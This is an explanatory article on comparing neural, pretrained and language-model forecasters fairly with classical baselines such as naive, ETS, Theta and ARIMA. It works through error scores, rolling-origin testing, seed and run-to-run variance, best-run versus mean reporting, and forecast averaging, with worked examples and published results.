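# Comparing deep learning and language-model forecasters fairly with classical baselines: random seeds, repeated runs and matched inputs

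## The forecasters, the scores and the two claims a comparison can support

Forecasting means using information available today to predict what nobody has yet observed. A forecaster might predict next month's sales from past sales, predict tomorrow's electricity demand from past demand and a weather report, or estimate the probability that a parliament passes a bill before the year ends. For most of the twentieth century, forecasters used short formulas, each fitted to a single series of numbers. Neural networks came later, followed by networks pretrained on very large collections of series and by large language models. Researchers usually argue for a new method by comparing its errors with those of the older formulas on the same data. But a smaller error is weak evidence that the method itself forecasts better if it had extra data or more tuning, or if its developers ran it five times and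 reported only the best result.

### The forecasters

A classical baseline is an established statistical method used to judge a new one. The simplest is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. Seasonal naive repeats the value from one season earlier, so next July's forecast is last July's figure. These rules are harder to beat than they look. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out that no method can beat the naive forecast on a random walk except by luck. A random walk is a series in which each value is the previous one plus pure noise, and they note that stock prices and wind speeds come close to being random walks.

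Exponential smoothing keeps a running level and updates it with every new value, $\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$, so the weight on old observations shrinks at a rate set by $\alpha$. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, and the whole family is called ETS. Theta removes the seasonal pattern, forecasts what is left with both a straight trend line and exponential smoothing, and averages the two forecasts. It won M3, a forecasting competition on 3,003 series whose results appeared in 2000. ARIMA predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, often after differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. Without the error terms and the differencing, it is plain autoregression. Automatic versions (AutoETS, AutoARIMA) try many variants and choose one using a statistical criterion that penalises complexity.

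Regression adds covariates, which are inputs other than the past of the series itself. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, divide covariates into static ones, such as a shop's location, those known in advance for the whole forecast period, such as public holidays, and those known only up to the present. Temperature belongs to the last group unless the forecaster also has a weather forecast. Gradient-boosted trees can use the same inputs. They consist of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Because the trees have no built-in representation of time, somebody must first turn the series into columns such as "value a week ago".

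A neural network passes recent values through layers of weights. Training adjusts these weights, which start as random numbers, to reduce the error. Many networks train on thousands of series at once, whereas classical software normally fits each series separately. Developers pretrain a time-series foundation model on a huge collection of series, and users apply it to new series without further training. Google Research released one such model, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes it as a network of 330 million parameters, pretrained on more than a trillion time points, that cuts a series into patches of 32 values and returns nine quantiles for each future step. The middle quantile is its point forecast.

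Developers use language models for forecasting in two ways. They give the model past values as text and ask it to continue the series, or they ask it for the probability of an event, often after letting it search for news. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys both uses and concludes that current evidence does not establish that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasters do. Language models may have an advantage in using text, because a policy announcement or a company filing may change the outlook before the numbers change.

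Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, argue that the division between "statistical" and "machine learning" methods, which organisers of forecasting competitions have used, is not fundamental. Hewamalage and colleagues object to papers that credit ARIMA with an ability to handle drifting series that machine learning lacks, because ARIMA only differences the series first, and anyone can do that before training a network. The boundary between a method and the preparation of its data is partly a matter of convention, so the phrase "the same method with different data" is ambiguous.

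### The scores

Write $y_{T+h}$ for the true value $h$ steps after the last known one, $\hat y_{T+h}$ for its forecast and $H$ for the horizon, the number of steps to predict. The two basic scores are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}\right| \qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}\right)^2$$

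Squaring gives one large miss more weight than several small ones. Both scores depend on the scale of the data, so an average taken over a bakery's sales and a national power grid would reflect almost nothing but the grid. The mean absolute scaled error, which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced, removes the scale by dividing by the average error of the seasonal naive rule over the known history:

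$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}$$

Here $m$ is the length of the season, 12 for monthly data and 1 where there is no season. A skill score instead compares a method's error $E$ with a baseline's error on the same test values:

$$\text{Skill}=1-\frac{E_{\text{method}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Zero means no better than the baseline, 1 means perfect, and a negative number means worse.

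A non-seasonal series might have the history 10, 12, 10, 12. Consecutive values differ by 2, so the denominator of MASE is 2. The next two values are 13 and 17.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Errors | MAE | MSE | MASE | Skill (on MAE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 12, 12 | 1, 5 | 3 | 13 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A | 13, 13 | 0, 4 | 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| B | 15, 15 | −2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

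A and B tie on MAE, but A has twice the MSE because its whole error falls on one step. Both beat the naive forecast by a third, but their MASE of exactly 1 suggests a tie with it because the denominator comes from the history, which was easier to forecast than the test period. The same thing happens in real results. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared methods on 1,045 monthly series. A seasonally adjusted naive forecast had a MASE of 0.76 over the first six months and 1.35 over months 13 to 18. The best methods also exceeded 1 in those later months, with a MASE of 1.17.

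To average results over many datasets, Shchur and colleagues divide each model's error on each task by that of seasonal naive, then take the geometric mean of the ratios, so that a halved error on one task and a doubled error on another cancel out. Studies that use data from the M competitions often also report sMAPE, a percentage score that divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the true value.

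The choice of score can determine which method ranks first. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated intermittent demand, with no sales in about 70% of periods, and found that TimesFM-3 had a MASE more than a fifth lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method. But a forecast of zero for every period had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every length of series. Forecasting the median minimises absolute error, which MASE is based on, and here the median was zero or close to it. Forecasting the mean minimises squared error, and on a scaled version of squared error TimesFM-3 did worse than the classical methods. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that introduce a related bias, perhaps unintentionally, by scoring on MAE when only the proposed method was trained to minimise absolute error and every rival was trained on squared error.

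Events need a different score, since the outcome is yes or no. The usual choice is the Brier score. If $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. For forecasts that give a full distribution over a number, the standard score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. Benchmarks often approximate CRPS by scoring a few quantiles.

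### Training, validation and test periods

These scores mean little if the forecaster had access to the values it had to predict, so researchers split each series by date into training, validation and test periods. They fit the model on the training period, then use the validation period to compare settings, such as how many past values a network receives (its lookback window), and keep the best. They should use the test period, which comes last, only once, because using it to choose settings makes it a second validation period.

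The simplest test has a fixed origin, which is the last data point the forecaster may use. Makridakis and colleagues did this by holding back the final 18 months of every series and forecasting them from the rest. This is reasonable with a thousand series, but with one or two, the result depends heavily on whether the held-back months happen to be calm or chaotic.

Rolling-origin testing repeats the forecast test from successive points in the series. Given 60 months of data and a horizon of six, a researcher can forecast months 37 to 42 from the first 36, then months 43 to 48 from the first 42, and so on to month 60. This gives four test windows instead of one and resembles what a business does when new figures arrive. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 windows for datasets with fewer than ten series and a single window for the very large ones. Because test values from one window become training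 data for the next, careless code can use them too early.

Dates give less protection with pretrained models, because the test values may already be in the pretraining data. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, cites a count by Meyer and colleagues, who found that only 6% of 401 datasets used across 22 foundation models had never appeared in the training data of any of those models. Ebrahim and colleagues generated their series from scratch for this reason. No model could already have been trained on those particular values, though TimesFM-3 may well have been trained on series of the same type, because its pretraining data include synthetic series.

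### Method claims and system claims

Suppose an electricity company compares a neural network with ARIMA for forecasting next-day demand. Both models receive past demand, but only the network receives the temperature forecast. If the network's forecasts are more accurate, the company could draw two different conclusions.

One is a system claim, that this complete package of method, data and tuning forecasts better than that one. The test supports this claim directly, and if the company's only options are these two packages, the result is enough to choose between them. The other is a method claim, that neural networks forecast demand better than ARIMA when everything else is equal. The test barely supports this claim. Cold days raise heating demand, so the temperature forecast might have produced the whole improvement. To find out, the company would have to add temperature to the ARIMA model,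 which standard software allows, or remove it from the network. If ARIMA with temperature forecasts as well as the network, the temperature data explains the improvement. If the network still forecasts better, the result gives the method claim some support, but questions about tuning and repeated runs remain.

Extra inputs can change a model's score by as much as the gap between competing models. Shchur and colleagues ran Chronos-2, a foundation model from Amazon, with and without covariates on 42 tasks that had time-varying covariates. Its skill against seasonal naive was 47.0% with them and 40.9% without. Over the full set of 100 tasks, Chronos-2 led the runner-up, TiRex, which ignores covariates, by 4.7 points. The two sets of tasks differ, so the figures cannot be subtracted directly, but extra inputs can clearly produce a lead of that size. Sometimes the classical methods receive the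 extra information instead. Ebrahim and colleagues told them the true length of the season and gave TimesFM-3 only the raw numbers.

A system claim also requires a fair comparison, which counts the costs of each system and uses a rival that a sensible user would choose. A company that already pays for weather data, for example, has no reason to leave it out of an ARIMA model. Researchers disagree about which of the two claims a public benchmark should test, but much of the confusion comes from papers that test systems and then report a result about methods.

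The distinction matters more because many of the wins reported for neural forecasters since 2018 have been neither large nor stable. In a study published in March 2018 by Makridakis and colleagues, the best neural network had an average MASE of 0.93, behind Theta at 0.90 and ARIMA at 0.89. Later wins for elaborate networks often shrank when a simple method was added to the comparison. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) compared plain autoregression with about two dozen deep models on a popular benchmark of hourly electricity-transformer readings. At 96 steps ahead, autoregression had an MSE of 0.358, lower than any of the deep models. Informer, the 2021 network that popularised the benchmark, had 0.865. Hyndman complained in August 2026 that papers still compare foundation models with weakened statistical baselines. Yet some leads have held up. *Statistical, Machine Learning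 and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the 2018 study, found that a combination of 200 deep networks beat a combination of ARIMA and ETS by 2.3% on MASE and 5.1% on sMAPE, though it took about two weeks of computing against 78 minutes. None of the four network types beat the statistical combination on its own. On fev-bench, the leading pretrained models have MASE skill scores between 26.5% and 35.5%, against 16.4% for a combination of statistical methods. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in any of 36 scenarios, and no classical method was as consistent. However, AutoARIMA was 21 to 24% more accurate on seasonal ARIMA series with at least four full cycles of history.

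## How much a score changes when the same model is run again

Neural forecasters often beat classical baselines by only a few percent, and retraining a network on the same data with the same settings can change its score by that much. Two published results on this variation seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. One study of financial forecasting attributes 0.01% of the variance in its scores to the choice of seed. In another study, a network's mean squared error averaged 33,705 over three seeds but was 1.40 when only its best runs counted. Neither result can be compared directly with the size of a lead over ARIMA.

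### Where the randomness comes from

Different random starting weights tend to produce different networks, because many sets of weights usually fit the training data about equally well. The order of the data matters too, because the program shuffles the training examples and updates the weights after each small batch. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout normally stops when training ends, and most networks then return the same forecast every time for the same input.

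A seed fixes these choices if it is set in every random number generator the program uses. Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, set it in Python, in a numerical library, and in PyTorch's separate generators for the processor and the graphics card. Results can still vary, because computers round as they add, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Graphics cards split long sums among many parallel units, and the order of addition can change with the hardware. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Saidd left PyTorch's strictest deterministic mode off, so the same seed may give slightly different results on another card.

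Differences in numerical precision can also affect a comparison. To prevent this, *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), a study of equally accurate models that forecast different trajectories, ran every evaluation in 32 bits, although it used a 16-bit format for part of the training. Parallel processing can also change the results obtained from the same seed. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) examined 11 programs that generate artificial series for training forecasting models. Most either ran as a single process or did not guarantee that the same seed would produce the same data with a different number of parallel workers.

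Most classical methods involve no random choices. Seasonal naive copies old values, and linear regression solves an equation. Software for ETS and ARIMA searches for the best parameters numerically, but it normally starts from the same point and follows the same steps, so the same version of the software gives the same forecast from the same data. Sprangers and colleagues mention an exception, bagged exponential smoothing, which fits the model to many randomly resampled versions of a series.

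A method without randomness can still be unstable. One extra month of data may lead AutoARIMA to choose a different variant and change its forecast considerably. This instability can show up in rolling-origin testing but never in repeated runs on the same data.

### Run-to-run variation and test-set error

Suppose a network's MASE is 0.02 lower than Theta's on 500 test series. If the researcher trained the network again, the difference would change. It would also change if the researcher kept the same trained network and drew another 500 series from the same source. After $n$ runs, all scored on the same test set, the average measured difference is

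$$\bar D=\delta+e_{\text{test}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference that endless runs on endless test data would give, $e_{\text{test}}$ is the luck of this particular test set, and $r_i$ is the luck of run $i$. The luck of the runs averages out as $n$ grows. The luck of the test set stays, because every run faces the same test values. If the two kinds of luck are independent, the variance of the measured difference is approximately

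$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D)\approx\frac{s^2}{n}+t^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation over runs and $t$ is the standard error due to the finite test set. With $s=0.006$ and $t=0.008$:

| Runs | Part from runs, $s/\sqrt n$ | Part from test set, $t$ | Standard error of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0080 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0027 | 0.0080 | 0.0084 |
| 20 | 0.0013 | 0.0080 | 0.0081 |

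Five runs give a clearly lower standard error than one, but fifteen more barely reduce it further, and no number of seeds can bring it below 0.0080 on the same test set. More test data would lower that limit. Four times as many independent test series would halve $t$ to 0.004, and a single run would then have a standard error of 0.0072, lower than that of twenty runs on the original test set.

In practice, $s$ and $t$ are uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for $s$ based on three runs extends from about half the calculated value to six times that value. Test windows that overlap, or series that rise and fall together, contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so $t$ is larger than a calculation that assumes independence would give. When two networks are compared, $s^2$ is the sum of their variances, and it is the variance of one network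 alone only if the other model is deterministic.

The formula also leaves out the effect of anything that stays fixed across the runs, such as the settings that a single tuning search happened to choose. Saidd cites *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) by Bouthillier and colleagues for the finding that changing the seed can change scores by more than switching between the algorithms being compared. Saidd also cites a 2018 paper by Henderson and colleagues for similar effects in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error.

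### Three seeds on fourteen datasets

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a preprint about unreliable claims in long-term forecasting, published both the average and the best result over three seeds. They tested five networks on 14 datasets, at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. DLinear, the simplest, splits a series into a trend and a remainder and applies a linear formula to each. PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and TimeMixer combines simple layers that work at several time scales. An automatic search limited to 40 trials chose each network's lookback window, learning rate and size by validation error, and the final model was then trained with each of the three seeds. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026),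 covers eight models and about 5,000 networks trained during tuning. The figures below come from the preprint, and each cell gives the mean MSE over the three seeds and then the lowest, both averaged over the four horizons.

| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity transformer (ETTh1) | 0.474 / 0.473 | 0.414 / 0.408 | 0.424 / 0.422 | 0.429 / 0.425 | 0.425 / 0.420 |
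| Weather | 0.244 / 0.244 | 0.225 / 0.224 | 0.239 / 0.237 | 0.231 / 0.225 | 0.224 / 0.222 |
| Exchange rates | 0.775 / 0.755 | 0.738 / 0.717 | 0.700 / 0.662 | 33,705 / 1.398 | 0.697 / 0.667 |
| Beijing air quality | 0.583 / 0.582 | 0.864 / 0.576 | 0.580 / 0.572 | 0.592 / 0.580 | 0.582 / 0.577 |
| Benzene concentration | 0.0082 / 0.0081 | 0.0111 / 0.0107 | 0.0117 / 0.0108 | 0.0082 / 0.0080 | 0.0915 / 0.0119 |

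DLinear's score barely changes between runs. Its mean exceeds its best result by 2.7% on exchange rates and by about 1% or less on the other 13 datasets. We would expect this of a linear model trained on squared error, because the loss has no separate local minima where different starting weights could get stuck. The larger networks also vary little on most datasets, usually by a few percent at most, but the gaps between them are often even smaller. On exchange rates, for example, TimeXer is ahead of iTransformer by 0.002 on the mean but behind it by 0.005 on the best run.

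Some runs fail. TimeMixer's mean of 33,705 comes entirely from the 336-step horizon, where its MSE averaged 134,815 over three seeds although its best run had an MSE of 1.58. At least one of the other two runs must therefore have had an MSE above 200,000. One or two failures among TimeMixer's 168 final runs (14 datasets, four horizons and three seeds) raise its average over the whole benchmark to 2,408, compared with 0.76 when only the best runs are counted. Its average rank barely changes, because a very bad result on one dataset can lower a model by only a few places. Milder failures are harder to notice. PatchTST ranks last on Beijing air quality by its mean but second by its best run because of the 96-step horizon, where its mean was 1.67 and its best run 0.52.

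Whether a failed run should count is debatable. A company that trained TimeMixer and saw an error of 200,000 would train it again, so a mean that includes that run describes a forecaster nobody would use. But a researcher who drops bad runs without reporting them hides how often the method fails, and may also drop runs that were merely unlucky. A reasonable compromise is to restart a run only when its validation error exceeds a limit set in advance, and to report the number of restarts. Using the test error instead would amount to picking the best seed.

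Some researchers deal with instability during tuning. *TACTiS* (2022), which introduced a transformer for probabilistic forecasts, trained each model five times on each of 50 random combinations of settings. It excluded any combination with a crashed run and chose the one whose worst score was best, because unstable training is undesirable in real use. *Chain-structured neural architecture search for financial time series forecasting* (2024) trained every candidate network 15 times and averaged the results. With up to 300 candidates in each of 27 searches, this meant up to 121,500 training runs, which is practical only for small networks.

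Brigato and colleagues also checked whether repeating the tuning search would change the results. For some of the models and datasets, they ran the whole search a second time at the 96-step horizon and trained three more final networks with the settings it found. The average errors of the two sets of networks were mostly very close. The two visible exceptions were PatchTST on Beijing air quality and TimeXer on benzene concentration, the same two combinations in which the mean error far exceeds that of the best run. The differences were smaller between the best networks of each set, which suggests that occasional bad training runs, more than unlucky settings, caused the disagreement. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often such runs occur. If one run in twenty fails, a set of three runs will contain no failures 86% of the time.

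### The 0.01% figure

Saidd reached a much more reassuring conclusion. The study compared nine networks on hourly prices for 12 assets: four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indices. Each network forecast 4 and 24 hours ahead and had three final runs per asset and horizon, which makes 648 final runs. Another 270 tuning trials bring the total to 918. None of the nine is a statistical method, although Saidd treats the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, as a classical reference point. Saidd then split the variance of the errors into a share for architecture, a share for the seed and a residual:

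| Errors | Architecture | Seed | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In price units | 99.90% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Standardised within each asset and horizon | 48.32% | 0.04% | 51.64% |
| Standardised, without the LSTM | 68.33% | 0.02% | 31.66% |

Saidd concludes from this that seed variance is negligible and that three seeds are enough, but the seed share, though tiny in all three rows, does not measure run-to-run variation. It reflects whether some seeds are better than others on average across all the networks. Suppose network A has errors of 10, 12 and 11 with seeds 123, 456 and 789, and network B has errors of 12, 10 and 11. Both networks vary from run to run, but the average error for every seed is 11, so the seed share is zero and all the variation ends up in the residual. There is no reason why seed 123 should give low errors for both an LSTM and a transformer, since the two networks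 use the random numbers in different ways. We should therefore expect a seed share close to zero even if every network is very unstable.

Saidd also reports the shares for single assets, and these allow a better estimate. Within one asset and one horizon, everything that architecture does not explain must come from differences between runs of the same network. At the 4-hour horizon the figures are:

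| Asset | Seed share | All variance between runs of the same network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin | 0.02% | 0.25% |
| Euro/dollar | 0.35% | 2.56% |
| Dow Jones | 0.01% | 0.92% |

Even these shares look small, mainly because some of the networks are very bad. A share of variance depends on which models are compared. If three networks have average errors of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 over runs, run-to-run variation makes up 60% of the total variance. Adding a fourth network, equally stable but with an average error of 8, reduces that share to about 0.001%, although the first three are exactly as hard to tell apart as before. The LSTM has a similar effect in Saidd's study. Its error on Bitcoin at 4 hours was 8,030, compared with 731 for the best network, and Saidd acknowledges that the LSTM largely explains the figure of 99.90%.

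Price scales matter too. An error of 731 on Bitcoin is in dollars, while the leading error on the euro is 0.0015, so raw errors mostly reflect Bitcoin and the share indices. Architecture cannot explain 99.90% of the variance among all 648 separate errors, because each network's average error differs too much between cryptocurrencies, currencies and indices. Calculating from Saidd's own averages, the most it could explain is about 51%. The 99.90% figure would make sense if the calculation first averaged each network's errors over all the assets, but that would also remove much of the variation between runs.

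Even when reruns account for a small share of the variance, their effect can be larger than the gap between the best models. For the euro, the nine networks' average errors at 4 hours range from 0.00152 to 0.00298. Given that spread, 2.56% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation over runs of about 0.00011, or 7% of the leader's error. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, led with an error of 0.00152 against PatchTST's 0.00153, a gap about a tenth of that standard deviation. The standard deviation is an average over all nine networks, however, and the two leaders may vary much less between runs than the rest, which can't be determined from the variance shares.

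The same applies to the closest comparison in the study, Bitcoin at 4 hours, where PatchTST had an average error of 731.05 and ModernTCN 731.63, a difference of 0.08%. Whether a fourth seed would reverse that order depends only on how much those two networks vary on that asset. Saidd's results do support the broader claim that choosing ModernTCN over an LSTM matters far more than choosing a seed. But some of the difference attributed to architecture may come from tuning. Each tuning search had only five trials and always used seed 42, so a network that got poor settings kept them in all three final runs.

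### Thirty seeds of one network

Häußer (2026), in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, tested echo state networks, which have a large internal layer whose weights are set at random and never trained. Training adjusts only the final step, a penalised linear regression that turns this layer's state into a forecast, so it is very fast. Häußer tried 1,320 settings on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series from the M4 competition, then ran the best setting for each frequency with 30 seeds, enough to show the whole distribution of scores.

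Across 30 seeds, the echo state network's average MASE ranged from 0.878 to 0.907 on the monthly series and from 1.078 to 1.089 on the quarterly ones. The scores were quite stable, with standard deviations of about 0.005 and 0.003, or 0.6% and 0.3% of the average. A 5% lead over ARIMA would hold with any of the 30 seeds, but a 1% lead on the monthly data might not. On a separate sample of monthly series, the network roughly tied with ARIMA on average MASE, so the choice of seed could determine which method appears more accurate.

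The test set adds more uncertainty than the seed. For nearly every seed on the monthly data, MASE has a standard deviation of about 0.68 across series, because some series are much harder to forecast than others. Over 2,400 series, this gives the average a standard error of 0.014, almost three times the standard deviation over seeds. The standard error of the difference between two methods is usually smaller, since a hard series tends to be hard for both and part of the error cancels. Even so, running a thirty-first seed would add very little here.

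Häußer's highest monthly score, 0.907, came from seed 840, largely because of one series. The network's MASE on that series was 60.4, whereas no other seed produced a MASE above 8.5 on any monthly series. One error of that size among 2,400 series raises the average by about 0.02. Without it, seed 840 would have scored better than most seeds, and its median MASE was ordinary. As with TimeMixer, the mean alone is misleading about a typical run, but the error would matter a great deal to a business that had to plan around that series.

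Seed 42 came first on the monthly data and tied for first on the quarterly data because Häußer had used it to choose the settings on the same series, so the search favoured settings that happened to suit that seed. The other seeds did not rank consistently across the two datasets. Seed 900 was second of 30 on the monthly series and in the worst third on the quarterly ones, while seed 622 did the opposite.

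The results also cast doubt on small score differences between settings. The 30 best monthly settings, all tested with seed 42, scored between 0.878 and 0.890. Changing only the seed moved the best setting's score from 0.878 to 0.894, even without the outlier. Some of the differences between settings may be real, because using the same seed removes part of the noise, but Häußer would have to repeat the search with other seeds to find out.

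Averages over thousands of series can hide large changes in individual forecasts. Häußer plots one monthly and one quarterly series for which forecasts from different seeds clearly differ in level and shape, although overall accuracy hardly changes. Someone who needs a forecast for one product faces all of this variation. For the same reason, $s$ should be larger on a benchmark with a handful of series than on one with thousands.

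### Models that nobody retrains

A researcher normally downloads a pretrained model as one fixed set of weights or sends requests to a company's server, so running it again means generating another forecast with the same model. Some models return the same forecast each time. TimesFM-3, for example, calculates its quantiles directly from the input, so its numbers don't change between runs, apart from rounding. A researcher could run it five times and accurately report a standard deviation of zero, but that wouldn't show how reliable the model's lead was.

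Other models draw random samples. Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2, converts values into a fixed vocabulary of tokens and generates possible futures one token at a time, much as a language model writes text. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a benchmark for pretrained forecasters, took 20 samples for each Chronos forecast. If the model's distribution for a future value has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of 20 samples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{20}$, or about $0.22\sigma$. This error is noticeable on a single series but mostly averages out over thousands. Drawing more samples also reduces it, which is easier than reducing the variation between training runs.

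Language models usually sample as well, so a model might put the chance of an election upset at 60% in one answer and 75% in the next. Developers can turn sampling off by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but a busy server may still return different answers because it groups requests together, which can change the order in which it adds numbers.

The variance formula also applies here if each complete set of answers counts as one run. Suppose a model answers 200 independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, and its answers scatter around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Differences between one set of answers and the next then give its average Brier score a standard deviation of about 0.0065. Chance in which events happen gives it a standard deviation of about 0.013. Asking every question 20 times reduces the variation from the answers to 0.0015 but does not change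 the variation from the events.

Treating the result as 4,000 independent observations gives a standard error of about 0.003, a quarter of the true value, because there are still only 200 events. Real questions are often related, for example when ten of them concern the same war, and this makes the true uncertainty even larger.

Repeated calls measure how much the output varies while the model, the prompt and the information stay fixed. Often the larger uncertainty lies in what stays fixed. A different wording of the question might change the forecasts systematically, and so might a different order of the news articles in the prompt. If a researcher writes $k$ equally reasonable prompts and makes $n$ calls with each, the variance becomes approximately

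$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D)\approx\frac{s_{\text{prompt}}^2}{k}+\frac{s_{\text{call}}^2}{kn}+t^2$$

Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.010 between prompts and 0.0065 between calls with the same prompt. Twenty calls with one prompt give a standard error of 0.0101, excluding error from the test set. Splitting the twenty calls evenly across five prompts reduces it to 0.0047. The What If TSF benchmark runs each language model three times, which gives some idea of the variation between calls but none of the variation between prompts. A claim that language models in general forecast better than a statistical method should not depend on the wording of one prompt. Testing one prompt is reasonable when the claim is about a particular system, such as a commercial forecasting service that uses a single prompt, because its customers care only about that prompt.

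Two runs a month apart may test different systems, because a company can change the model without changing the product name, and a model that searches for news will find different articles a week later. The difference between the two scores is then not part of $s$ or $t$, and their average describes neither system. If a study records the exact version, prompt, sampling settings and date of each call, readers can at least see that this happened. But nobody can repeat the test if the company has withdrawn the old version.

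Pretraining is also random. Developers start from random weights and go through the data in a random order, so another seed would produce a somewhat different TimesFM-3 or Chronos-2. They almost never repeat pretraining to measure this variation, because it costs too much. Like most benchmarks, *GIFT-Eval* tested the public versions of its foundation models, so each design is represented by one pretraining run. This is no problem for a company deciding whether to use a particular model, because the weights it downloads are the ones in the test. But a claim about the method rests on $n=1$, however many times anyone calls the model. If the scores of two pretrained models differ by 1%, the cause may be their architectures, their training data or chance in a single pretraining run, and hardly anybody has measured $s$ for pretraining.

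## Average score, best score and averaged forecast

A researcher who trains a network five times gets five forecasts and five scores, but a results table usually has room for one number per method. Suppose the true value turns out to be 100. The five runs forecast 97, 105, 107, 99 and 107, and a classical method forecasts 104. The researcher can sum up the five runs in three ways:

| Number reported | Calculation | Squared error |
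| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | Mean of 9, 25, 49, 1 and 49 | 26.6 |
| Best score | Lowest of the five | 1.0 |
| Score of the averaged forecast | (103 − 100)² | 9.0 |
| Classical method, for comparison | (104 − 100)² | 16.0 |

The classical method beats the network's average score but loses to its best score and its averaged forecast. All three scores are correct, but they describe different forecasters. The average score is what somebody who trains the network once should expect. The averaged forecast is a simple ensemble that anyone can produce by training the network five times. The best run can't be selected in advance, because picking 99 as the closest forecast requires knowing that the answer was 100.

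### Why averaging forecasts reduces the error

Write $f_i$ for the forecast of run $i$, $\bar f$ for the average of the $n$ forecasts and $y$ for the true value. Each run's error has two parts:

$$f_i-y=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$$

Squaring the right-hand side produces the squares of both parts and a cross term, $2(f_i-\bar f)(\bar f-y)$. The cross terms add up to zero over the runs, because deviations from an average always do. What remains, after rearranging, is

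$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the runs minus the spread of their forecasts. Machine-learning researchers call this the ambiguity decomposition. In the example the spread is 17.6, and 26.6 − 17.6 = 9.0. Since the spread is never negative, the averaged forecast's squared error is never higher than the runs' average squared error. The decomposition holds for every step of every series, so it also holds for the MSE over a whole benchmark, and for the Brier score.

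The gain from averaging depends on how much the forecasts differ, not on how much their scores differ. If two runs forecast 95 and 105 and the answer is 100, each has a squared error of 25, but their averaged forecast has an error of 0. A network whose benchmark score hardly changes between seeds may therefore still gain a lot from averaging. Häußer's echo state networks had nearly constant average scores over 30 seeds, although their forecasts for individual series clearly differed.

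More runs bring less and less. If single runs scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$ around a central forecast whose own error is $b$, the expected squared error of an average of $n$ independent runs is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging the forecasts from five runs removes 80% of the variance $\sigma^2$, and averaging twenty removes 95%. Averaging does not reduce the squared bias $b^2$, however many runs are used, so it does not correct a network that always forecasts too high. It also leaves ARIMA's forecast unchanged, because repeated fits give identical forecasts.

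For a language model, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its answers to one question. In the earlier example, where events occur 70% of the time and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the expected Brier score is 0.22 for a single answer and 0.2105 for the average of 20 answers. Averaging improves the score by 4% without new information or a better model. A baseline that produces one fixed probability, such as the historical frequency of similar events, does not improve when its repeated forecasts are averaged.

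The exact identity does not hold for absolute error, but the averaged forecast's error is never larger than the average error of the runs. The five runs have an average absolute error of 4.6, and the averaged forecast has an error of 3. Averaging brings no gain when every run errs in the same direction.

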